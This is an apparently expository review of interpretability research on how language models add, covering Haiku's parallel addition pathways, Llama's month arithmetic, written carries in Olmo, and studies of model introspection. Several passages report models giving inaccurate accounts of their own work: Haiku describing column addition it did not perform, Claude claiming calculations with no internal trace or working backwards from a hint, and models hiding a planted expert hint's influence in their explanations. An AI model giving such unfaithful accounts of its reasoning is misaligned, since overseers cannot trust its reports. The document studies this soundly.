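The choice between 9 and 27 depends on the context. A group of features responds to expressions in which a sum is about to be multiplied. These expression features help activate both lookup-table features, which strengthens the route to 27. They also activate a feature that seems to represent "9, as an intermediate step".

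The output this last feature suppresses most strongly is "9", but Lindsey and colleagues point out that its effect is weak in the graph, where the strongest influences against 9 come from error nodes. The graph therefore explains 27's high score reasonably well but 9's low score poorly. Strong suppression of 9 may be unnecessary, because the model outputs the answer with the highest total and several routes support 27.

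The researchers don't report interventions on this prompt. If their account is right, suppressing the expression features should make Haiku more likely to answer 9.

### Months as numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* studies reuse more systematically, in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock.

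To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It stores the months on a circle with twelve positions, but it doesn't rotate six positions from August, even though that would reach February without a special step for the end of the year.

Llama's mistakes are the simplest evidence against rotation. If it rotated around a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. But for offsets of up to 24 months, Llama answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, and only 55% when it was larger. For hours, the figures were 100% and 61%.

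The timing also fits. Probes could find the twelve-month circle at the token for the month in the question. At the last token, where the model computes the answer, they couldn't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, after the addition at layer 18.

### Copying sums between tasks

If Llama represents "six months after August" as 14, its internal result for that question should be interchangeable with its result for 6+8. The researchers tested this by copying the result of each task into the other. They used distributed alignment search, the method from the carry tests, to find the directions in which each task stores its result, and copied only those.

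In one direction, the researchers copied the result of a written sum into a question about months. Copying from "6+8=" should make Llama answer February, whatever the question was. At layer 18, the answer changed as predicted at least 40% of the time for each of months, weekdays and hours. For months, the predicted answer appeared about as often as Llama correctly answers ordinary questions of the same size, so the copied number worked almost as well as one the model computed itself.

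In the other direction, they copied the result of a month question into a written sum. Copying from "six months after August" should make Llama answer 14. Including one systematic error, this worked more than 60% of the time, and it never made the model more likely to name a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them made Llama output 3 and 15, respectively. So at layer 18, the model hasn't yet converted the sum to a month.

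The systematic error was an extra 100. Copying the result for "six months after August" made both 14 and 114 more likely, and 114 sometimes ranked first. The researchers suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds digit in these questions because calculations with months never require it. Haiku's "sum = _95" feature also leaves the hundreds digit unspecified.

The copying also shows where some mistakes come from. To find the month twenty months after October, the tenth month, Llama has to add 10 and 20 and then convert 30 into June. When Llama got month questions like this wrong, copying the result into a written sum still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. Llama often adds correctly and then fails to convert the sum into a month.

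### The 28 shared neurons

The 28 addition neurons in layer 18 fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Questions about months need 16 of these neurons, and questions about weekdays need 15. The neurons these questions don't need have the longer periods, which makes sense because the sums are small. Questions about hours use 26 neurons, including one from outside the set of 28.

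The table shows Llama's accuracy when the researchers changed these neurons. It covers one full cycle of weekdays, months and hours, and numbers from 1 to 100 for written sums.

| Task | Intact | Only the 28 neurons active in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | The 28 with signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% |
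| Written sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% |

These 28 neurons are only 0.2% of the layer, yet all four tasks depend on them. Accuracy still stayed well above chance when the neurons were set to zero. On the months task it was 37%, while random guessing would be right 8% of the time, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

Individual groups of neurons have the effects that their periods imply. For example, zeroing only the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the correct month to the months on either side, which have the wrong parity.

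The researchers also tried to set the sum directly. They trained probes on written sums to find the circles, then used the same directions to change the answers to the other questions. They set the angle on each circle to the target sum's position. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. To get June, the sum must be 6, so the angle on the period-10 circle has to move from 252° to 216°, and the angles on the other circles change to match.

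On average, this moved the answer to the intended month, weekday or hour. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the results varied by question. Steering worked well for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The copying experiments are better evidence because they used activity the model itself had produced.

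It is also unclear how Llama numbers the weekdays. The copying results make sense only if Monday counts as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers are confident only that Llama uses the same neurons for the days.

### How general is the addition?

Both models reuse parts of their addition machinery in text that contains no written sum. Goodfire attributes this to the limited number of parameters in a model, which leads training to favour using the same ones for related tasks. The reuse is also evidence against the idea that these models memorise answers to particular prompts.

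In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that a general circuit like Llama's gives reason to trust a model's answers to questions it hasn't seen before, provided that the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit controls the output. These conditions matter because Llama often adds correctly but still gives the wrong answer when the sum goes past December.

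Llama's accuracy also depends on how the question is worded, so having a general way to add evidently doesn't guarantee that the model can apply it. Llama answered 81% of month questions correctly in the standard wording, 51% when the question was about the month of a birthday, and only 19% when it was about the month in which a pregnant woman would give birth. Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy in these versions too, so the model was still using them to some extent.

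In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as written sums, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

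Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same neurons rather than from separate circuits. There is good evidence that the formats share neurons, but the repair is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because the neurons are in layer 16 and later, where the model is already producing the answer. Copying their activity may just copy the right answer, and the original mistake could lie in an earlier step, such as working out which numbers to add.

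None of this establishes that Haiku converts months to numbers as Llama does, but the Haiku feature for numbers ending in 6 is also active on "June", which hints that it might. The question "What month is nine months after June?" would be a good test. If Haiku adds 6 and 9 to get 15, the _6 + _9 feature should be active, and the answer should be March. Replacing that feature with _9 + _9, as in the citation experiment, should change the sum to 18 and the answer to June.

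## The model's own account: carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether Haiku could describe how it adds. They asked it for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3+5+1=9).

Every step in this reply is correct, and together the steps prove that the answer is 95. But they describe column addition, which shares little with the attribution graph for the same sum beyond a step that combines the 6 and the 9. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku has no "metacognitive" insight into how it adds. In its plain-language summary, Anthropic writes slightly more cautiously that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategies.

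### Comparing the reply with the graph

| Part of the reply | Closest counterpart in the graph | Match |
|---|---|---|
| "I added the ones (6+9=15)" | _6 + _9, which promotes "sum = _5" | Partial |
| "carried the 1" | None reported | None |
| "then added the tens (3+5+1=9)" | None reported; the size estimate "sum ~92" does a similar job | None |
| Not mentioned | ~36 + ~60 and the other size features | – |

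The lookup-table feature _6 + _9 combines the same two digits as the first step of the reply. But it promotes every number ending in 5, so the 1 in 15 has no special role.

The researchers report no path that adds 1 to a tens digit, and no feature for 3+5. The 9 in 95 comes from the estimate of the whole sum.

The order is different too, because the graph has two calculations in parallel.

Almost any explanation of why 36+59 ends in 5 would mention the 6 and the 9, so the partial match on 6+9 is not evidence that the model has partial insight into how it adds.

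### The argument as a set of premises

The case that Haiku lacks insight into its method rests on four premises:

1. The graph correctly describes how Haiku gets 95 from "calc: 36+59=".
2. Haiku got the 95 in the dialogue in the same way.
3. Haiku's reply is a report of how it got that 95.
4. The report does not match what happened.

If all four premises are true, Haiku gave an inaccurate report. To show that Haiku also lacked insight into its method, the argument needs a fifth premise, because someone can know how they did something and still describe it badly. The fifth premise is that a model with insight into its method would have reported it accurately when asked.

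### Is the graph right about this 95?

The evidence for the first premise is stronger for the two separate pathways in the graph, which the interventions support, than for the absence of a carry feature. Such a feature could be hidden in the activity that the transcoder misses.

A hidden carry would make the second step of Haiku's reply true, and perhaps the third, but the reply would still omit the size estimate. At best, it would be incomplete rather than wrong, which is a milder fault, especially as the researchers had asked for a brief answer. But when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed _6 + _9, Haiku's answers fell within a narrow range, which counts against a tens digit that depends on a carried 1.

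The second premise needs support because the dialogue, unlike the original prompt, asks a question in ordinary English, and Haiku could in principle add differently in conversation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku produced 95 in the dialogue and found the same set of input, add, lookup-table and sum features.

The number 95 appears twice in the dialogue, first as the one-word answer and again at the end of the explanation, and the researchers don't specify which one they traced. They almost certainly mean the first, since Haiku could have copied the second from its earlier answer. The follow-up question can't have affected the first 95, because attention draws only on earlier tokens. The check is brief, and the researchers report no interventions on the dialogue, but their finding makes it much harder to argue that Haiku used column addition this time.

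### A history or a justification?

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Someone who asks "How did you get that?" may want the history of an answer or a justification of it. A teacher who asks a pupil this usually wants to see working that proves the answer, and Haiku's reply provides that without error. Similarly, someone who simply remembers that 7×8=56 might reply that 7×7 is 49 and another 7 makes 56. Most people would accept that reply without taking it as a claim about how the person recalled the answer.

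The best response to this objection is that Haiku wrote, in the first person and the past tense, that it had added, carried and added again. Taken literally, that describes a series of events. But people use the same form when they justify an answer, so the wording doesn't establish whether Haiku was reporting its steps or justifying its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues report asking Haiku only one question about its method. More pointed questions might show whether its reply was meant as a description of what it did or only as a justification of the answer. Researchers could ask Haiku whether it had estimated the size of the answer, or describe column addition and two parallel pathways and ask which is closer to what it did. If it still picked column addition, the original reply would be much harder to read as a mere justification.

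### From one inaccurate reply to a lack of insight

The evidence is also limited to one reply to one question about one sum. It shows that Haiku can inaccurately describe a calculation it gets right, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether a differently worded question would also get an inaccurate answer. Haiku would probably explain other sums with a carry in much the same way, since that is how people usually explain them, but this is a guess.

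The result may not hold for later Claude models, which would have to be tested separately. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, showed the most introspective awareness.

A more technical objection is that Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku computed 95 but not how it produced its explanation, so their evidence doesn't show why it gave that explanation.

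Haiku produces an explanation of this kind in a separate computation. When it starts writing, the 95 is already in the text, and it runs a new forward pass for every token of the explanation. Attention lets those passes draw on activity from the earlier calculation, but they don't necessarily do so. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that a transcript can't show whether they did. If an explanation omits the real cause of an answer, the model may have constructed the explanation from the answer alone, or the cause may have influenced the explanation without appearing in it.

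Eftekharizadeh's experiments show how hard it is to tell these apart, even with access to a model's internal activity. The models answered multiple-choice questions that included a claim that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the claim raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when asked to explain their choice, three of the four models tested cited the expert's opinion in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

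In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a set of directions in the internal activity that identified the expert's supposed choice very well (R² = 0.95). Changing the activity along these directions altered the model's predictions while it was explaining its answer. However, directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had named. The study leaves open whether the explanations draw on the real cause.

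Tracing Haiku's explanation would raise a similar problem. Haiku has to work out 6+9 again to write "6+9=15", so the _6 + _9 feature would probably be active then even if the explanation made no use of the earlier calculation. Finding a size feature such as ~36 + ~60 would be more interesting, because the explanation never mentions an estimate. But that feature might be active only because Haiku added 36 and 59 a second time.

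This objection is strong against the claim that the original calculation had no influence on Haiku's explanation, but weaker against the claim that the explanation is a poor guide to the calculation. If the size estimate influenced the wording but never appeared in it, a reader would still believe that Haiku carries the 1. Which claim matters depends on what "insight" means. For instance, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires a causal connection between the internal process and the content of the report.

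### Why the explanation would differ from the mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations of sums, mostly written by people who learned column addition at school. By learning to predict this text, the model learns to write similar explanations.

The training text supplies only the answers to sums, not a method for computing them in a single forward pass. When the model gives 95 too low a probability after "36+59=", backpropagation computes how each weight contributed to the error, and training adjusts the weights to make 95 more likely. Training can reinforce any mechanism that produces the right answer, even one that a person wouldn't recognise.

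The model learned both to add and to explain addition by predicting text. A written explanation gives it steps to imitate, while a bare sum gives it only the result. This training never compares the model's explanations with its internal mechanism, so it doesn't directly push them to agree. Later training with human feedback seems unlikely to fix this by itself, because a person rating an explanation can check the arithmetic but can't see the mechanism.

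Half of this account has some support. Anthropic's 18-layer research model was only pretrained but has similar addition features, so learning to predict text is enough to produce the mechanism. The other half, about explanations, is plausible but has not been tested directly, and Anthropic writes in its summary only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference in learning. Researchers could test it by training small models on text in which every written explanation uses another method, such as adding the tens first. If the account is right, the models' explanations should change, but they should still add in a single pass in much the same way.

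This explains why a model's description of its method need not match the method it used, but a model could still learn to report parts of its own processing if this helped with other tasks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, suggests that later Claude models can report some of their internal representations, but that much of their automatic processing bypasses them. For the prompt "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the researchers found representations of 21, 42 and 49, the results of the successive steps, appearing one after another in Claude Opus 4.5. A model might be able to report that it had reached 21 without having access to how it added 4 and 17.

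In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues write that people can introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step calculations. For other processes, people often give a fictitious explanation. The commentary cites Haiku's addition as a similar case, but cautions that such a dissociation in language models "isn't yet sufficiently documented". It also describes the verbal report as having little to do with how the model got its result, which is slightly too strong because the report partly matches the computation on 6+9.

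### Working written before the answer

Haiku described carrying the 1 only after it had answered, so the description can't have helped produce the answer. If the researchers had asked it to work step by step first, it might have written almost the same words, but they could have helped, because each written step becomes part of the input for the next. After writing that 6+9=15 and that it carries the 1, a model can use the written 1 when it adds the tens, so a later statement that it carried the 1 could be true.

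The steps a model writes out before its answer can also be misleading. When Anthropic gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones, which included features for the square root of 64. But when the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, and the researchers could find no trace of it. When Claude was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

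Still, there is evidence that a model can use written steps for some of its reasoning. For the July 2026 paper, Anthropic researchers removed the most active of the reportable representations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps hold information the model would otherwise have to keep internally.

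### Hiding the carry from Olmo

The most direct evidence on written carries comes from *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, a 2026 study by Niall Dalton of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Its developers released a version of the model from each of three successive stages of training:

- **SFT** (supervised fine-tuning), in which the model learns to imitate example responses.
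- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses.
- **RLVR** (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards), in which it gets rewards for answers that a program can check.

Dalton asked each version to add two-, four- and six-digit numbers, with and without written working. The comparison covers only the sums that a version finished both ways. Working raised accuracy from 79.1% to 84.1% after SFT and from 86.9% to 93.1% after RLVR, but lowered it from 83.3% to 80.8% after DPO. Only the gain after RLVR was statistically significant. But it was not significantly larger than the gain after SFT, so there is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning made working more helpful.

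To find out which parts of the working matter, Dalton split it into short steps and prevented all later tokens from attending to one step at a time. The effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without access to the step,

D = Σ p · ln(p / q)

where p is the normal probability of a token, q is its probability with the step hidden, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. As a made-up example, suppose that there are only two possible tokens, with normal probabilities of 90% and 10%. If hiding a step changes these to 45% and 55%, D is about 0.45. A step's importance score is its largest average effect on any one later step or on the answer, whichever is greater.

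Steps that add a carry from the previous column or pick out the digits of the numbers scored higher after DPO and RLVR than after SFT. Steps that only repeat the question or format the text scored low at every stage.

Each step mostly influenced the steps soon after it. Hiding a step changed the predictions for the next one by an average of 0.75 after SFT, 1.32 after DPO and 1.42 after RLVR, across all kinds of step. It changed the predictions for steps at least eleven places later by no more than about 0.02. An early carry can still affect the answer if each step uses the result of the one before it.

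A step can score high by influencing later text without improving it. After DPO, the model was about as sensitive to its carry steps as after RLVR, but showing its working didn't make it more accurate.

In these tests the rest of the text stayed fixed. Dalton also kept part of the RLVR version's unfinished working hidden while the models wrote their own continuations. Hiding only the step that uses a carry was not much more disruptive than hiding a random step, perhaps because the previous step often states the same carry. Hiding both steps had a much larger effect. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

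| Version | Nothing hidden | Two random steps hidden | Both carry steps hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| RLVR | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

These results suggest that Olmo uses its written carries, but they don't isolate the effect of the carry, because hiding both steps also changed digits in other columns and made the DPO and RLVR versions less likely to finish their answers. The results also don't show a clear change over training. Only after RLVR was it statistically clear that hiding both steps disrupted the digit in the column that receives the carry more than hiding random steps did, and Dalton did not find a significant difference between the RLVR and SFT versions.

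### Exchanging written working

Dalton also had one version of the model write the answer from another version's working. If later training mainly teaches a model to use working better, the RLVR version should benefit most from any working it reads. If later training mainly teaches a model to write better working, every version should benefit from reading the RLVR version's working.

The results favour the second possibility. The table shows accuracy on 100 sums of two- or four-digit numbers, with the working complete except for the final answer.

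| Version that answers | No working | Working by SFT version | Working by RLVR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| RLVR | 98% | 91% | 95% |

Both versions scored higher when given working written by the RLVR version, and a separate test that included the DPO version showed the same pattern. The scores were close to the accuracy of the working itself. The SFT version had originally answered 90 of these sums correctly, and the RLVR version 97. Both versions were most accurate with no working, so on sums this short the working mainly gave them a chance to make mistakes.

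On ten of the sums, both versions answered correctly without writing out any working, but the SFT version's working led to a wrong answer. Given that working, the SFT version repeated the wrong answer on all ten, while the RLVR version repeated it on seven and answered the other three correctly.

Accuracy fell even further, to between 17% and 22%, when Dalton cut the working off two-thirds of the way through and asked for an answer immediately. The model may still have had the information it needed. If the text stopped in the middle of a column, an intermediate number was a likely continuation.

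So what Olmo writes before an answer can make the answer better or worse. But the written working is still an incomplete description of how Olmo adds. When a model writes that 6+9=15, the text doesn't show how the model got 15.

### Trying to change the carry internally

Written carries influence Olmo's answers. Dalton tested whether the SFT and RLVR versions also have an internal carry that researchers can control. Probes of the model's activity at the end of the prompt predicted whether a column received a carry with an average accuracy of 71% to 74%, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the activity along the probe's direction made the answer with the opposite carry no more likely than pushing it in random directions did.

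Dalton then used a version of distributed alignment search, the method from the carry tests on Llama, to learn which part of the activity to swap between two four-digit sums. For example, 2718+1348=4066 has a carry into the tens column, while 1234+5142=6376 does not. Copying only that carry into the second sum should change its answer from 6376 to 6386.

On 64 new pairs, the swap produced exactly the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) with the SFT version and eight pairs (12.5%) with the RLVR version, even though the method had selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions of the model's activity at that point. The swap also changed digits that should have stayed the same. These were preserved in only 62.5% of cases for the SFT version and 90.3% for the RLVR version. A simpler method, which copied all the activity at the eight tokens just before the column in question, never produced the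 predicted answer on another 64 pairs.

The swaps took place at particular points in the working, so the model could have bypassed them by using the original carry if earlier text still stated it. The results from hiding steps make this plausible, since the model could often do without one carry statement while the neighbouring one remained visible. Dalton suggests several other explanations, including a carry spread over many parts of the model, one stored in a non-linear form, and a poor choice of where to intervene. The model may also have no single variable for the carry.

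The failure is therefore only weak evidence that Olmo lacks an internal carry, and even weaker evidence about Haiku. A closer comparison would have Haiku write out column addition for 36+59 before answering, and then trace the 9 in the tens column. If that 9 depended on the written 1, Haiku's explanation that it carried the one, which was inaccurate for the one-word answer, would be at least partly accurate for the written-out addition.

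## What would make such an account a true self-report

An accurate reply from Haiku would not have been enough to show insight either. Suppose another model does add column by column, but gives that explanation only because people describe addition that way. Its explanation is true, but it would have given the same one if it had added the way Haiku does.

### Four conditions for introspection

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets conditions that exclude such cases in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. For a model's description of its internal state to show introspective awareness, it must meet four criteria:

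- **Accuracy.** The description is correct.
- **Grounding.** The description causally depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality.** This influence does not pass through text that the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model internally registers the fact about its own state before or while it reports it.

A correct answer can still fail the last criterion. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may begin with "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer. The stimulation then makes "love" the next word, even though nothing in the model recognised the state before the word appeared.

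Lindsey cites models' wrong descriptions of their own calculations as failures of accuracy. The column-adding model fails on grounding instead. Lindsey's example of a grounding failure is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting its architecture.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan use a looser definition, which requires that the report be accurate and that a causal process link it to the state or mechanism it describes. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. They reject this claim as mimicry of human reports.

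They accept a second case, in which Gemini wrote a sentence and then judged whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. At a high setting, it wrote a very odd sentence and correctly answered "high". Lindsey's internality criterion excludes this case because anyone who read the sentence could have drawn the same conclusion.

The two definitions also disagree about a model that writes out column addition before answering and is then asked about its method.

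| Requirement | Haiku's reply | Model that carries, but says so out of habit | Model that reads the carry in its own written working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly not met | Met | Met, if it used the written carry |
| Grounding | Not shown | Not met | Met |
| Internality | Not shown | Not met | Not met |
| Metacognitive representation | Not shown | Not met | Not shown |
| Comșa and Shanahan's definition | Not met | Not met | Met |

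When Haiku explained its answer, it could read the 95 it had written, but the 95 doesn't show which method produced it. Researchers could test whether the explanation is grounded in the computation by suppressing the size features while Haiku works out the sum, making it write 95 anyway, and checking whether the explanation changes. The explanation probably would not change, because a model can write an explanation about carrying from "36+59" and "95" alone.

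The column-adding model is hypothetical for now. Dalton notes in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* that no earlier study had found an internal representation that changes a digit correctly, updates the resulting carry and leaves the rest of the calculation intact. Without something like that, it is hard to show that a model's claim to have carried is even accurate.

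### Planting a concept and asking about it

Most questions about a model's internal state have no known right answer. Lindsey avoids this problem by inserting a known state into the model. Lindsey records the model's activity on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracts its average activity on the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference is a list of numbers that represents "bread". Lindsey adds these numbers to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detects an injected thought.

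Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials, at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported an injected thought. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

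Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the models tested. A variant of it with less training to refuse requests reported an injection significantly more often when there was one than when there wasn't. So the model that misdescribed how it adds may have some ability of this kind.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking "How did you get that?" The researchers inserted a random word into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident. But if the researchers had planted the word's concept in the model's activity before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended. Planting the concept afterwards did not have this effect, so the answer depended partly on earlier internal activity and not just on the text. Even so, the model invented reasons for having chosen the word.

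In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B, detect and name injected concepts. They found that features in the layers after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that promote the answer "No". Naming the concept relies on largely different mechanisms in later layers. A model can therefore detect a change without being able to identify it.

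The ability to detect an injection seems to come from later training. Before it, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In the finished model, removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected the injection and named the concept correctly on only 24.1% of trials.

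### Where was the change?

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task that is easier to score. They showed a model ten labelled words and planted a concept at one of them, or at none. The text was the same either way. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none", and only its first token counted.

| Model | Correct position when there was an injection | Correct "none" when there was not |
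|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that had worked best on separate data. Inserting random directions of the same size led to below-chance accuracy, so a large disturbance alone is not enough for above-chance accuracy.

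The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. "Gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two later "router" heads help select the position. The researchers gave the gate heads the outputs they produce when the injection is at one word, and gave the router heads the outputs they produce when it is at another. The models named the router heads' word on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word on 3% to 5%.

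This is good evidence that an internal change can cause a correct report of that change, because the text didn't reveal the position and the model hadn't written anything yet.

### The dispute over what these reports mean

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that results like Lindsey's don't establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, they require privileged access, meaning the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. They also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations.

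Some earlier experiments fail the first requirement. In one, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by a model's internal activity and asked the model to predict the groups from examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings alone, and these did at least as well as the model, so the model could have succeeded using the sentences alone.

Planted concepts pass this test, but Singh and colleagues suspect that models only notice that something is unusual. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but nobody altered its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought anyway. When the researchers added a separate answer option for manipulation through the prompt, the models still couldn't tell it apart from injection.

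This control weakens the claim that the models detect interventions as such, but it doesn't show that they lack introspection. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine monitor of internal states might not know where a change came from. They also couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter those models' activity.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspective if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. So the disagreement is partly about the definition. Singh and colleagues describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. The statement is accurate and grounded, but they would not call the program introspective. Reliable reports alone can't show that a language model does more than this program does.

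The facts are also disputed. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. A randomly chosen altered run looked more like a "yes" than a randomly chosen unaltered one with probability 0.5007, where guessing would give 0.5.

However, the information was present in the internal states of two of the models, where a simple probe could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. A model trained specifically to report such changes did so almost perfectly. Ferrara concludes that the models fail to carry the information from their internal states into their reports.

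Zou and colleagues got much better results from models of similar size. They chose the layer, the strength and the concepts to maximise accuracy, which probably explains part of the difference. If so, small models can report some internal changes under favourable conditions but are unreliable in general. Haiku's activity could likewise contain a size estimate that later layers use for the answer but that never affects its explanation.

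### A concept is not a procedure

Even a model that reliably detected planted concepts might be unable to describe how it adds. In the main experiment, the planted concept was a single, strong pattern that lasted throughout the answer and corresponded to an ordinary word. Lindsey points out that naming the concept is the less surprising part, since models influenced this way tend to talk about the concept anyway. A feature such as "sum ~92" has no everyday name, and the model uses it only to produce one token.

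A procedure also involves relations between states, so a true account from Haiku would have to say that it estimated the sum's size and found the last digit separately, and that the two results then combined. Even if attention brought the earlier activity of "sum ~92" and "sum = _5" to the explanation, that activity wouldn't show which features caused which. Those causal relations depend on the weights connecting the features, and attention moves activity between tokens, not weights. To deny that it had carried the 1, Haiku would also have to detect that this step was absent.

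Lindsey suggests that models may have several narrow circuits, each supporting one introspective ability. Planting a concept worked best at different layers in the injected-thought experiment and the experiment about unintended words, which supports this idea. If it is right, success at one kind of self-report is weak evidence of success at another, so a model's account of its arithmetic needs its own test.

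### Do the answer and the report share a mechanism?

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, propose a way to test grounding that doesn't require understanding the report. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose between products on behalf of fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences, such as how much a washing machine's noise matters compared with its price. They generated these preferences randomly, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense, and they never trained it to describe them.

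After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices followed the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reported preferences barely matched its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers now had two versions that chose well, but only the later one described its choices accurately.

On top of each version, they trained small add-ons for new characters, which produced 32 matched pairs. They then scored how much each part of an add-on contributed to the choices and to the reports. If d is the list of scores for choices and r the list for reports, the similarity is

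similarity = (d · r) / (|d| |r|)

Suppose three parts have scores of 3, 1 and 0 for choices. If their scores for reports are 3, 0 and 1, the similarity is 0.9. If their scores for reports are 0, 1 and 3, the similarity is 0.1.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers also identified the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other task with only those parts active. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the add-on's effect. This supports the idea that their choices and reports rely on the same stored preferences.

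We can't yet use the test to judge a single model, because the two groups overlap. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as evidence for an accurate report but say that low similarity is not strong evidence against one. They suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which is what the column-adding model would be.

### Applying the test to 36+59

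The simplest version of the test would compare the parts of Haiku that produce 95 with those that produce its explanation. The two could look misleadingly similar, because Haiku probably uses the _6 + _9 feature again when it writes "6+9=15".

The scores for the report should therefore concern only the choice of method. Researchers could measure what makes Haiku write "carried" instead of "estimated", for example:

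report score = logit("carried") − logit("estimated")

They would then need to find out whether the parts that influence this difference are also the ones that determine how Haiku adds.

Researchers would also need other models for comparison, including some that add in different ways. It is hard to train a model to use a chosen method, because training on correct answers doesn't determine which method it learns. They could instead train many small models and sort them by their internal mechanisms. If the models' explanations depend on how they add, explanations from models that carry should mention carrying more often than explanations from models that estimate.

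Addition is a poor task for this, since almost every written explanation mentions carrying. An invented operation with several possible methods would be better, because the model couldn't repeat a standard human explanation. The random preferences in the original experiment served the same purpose.

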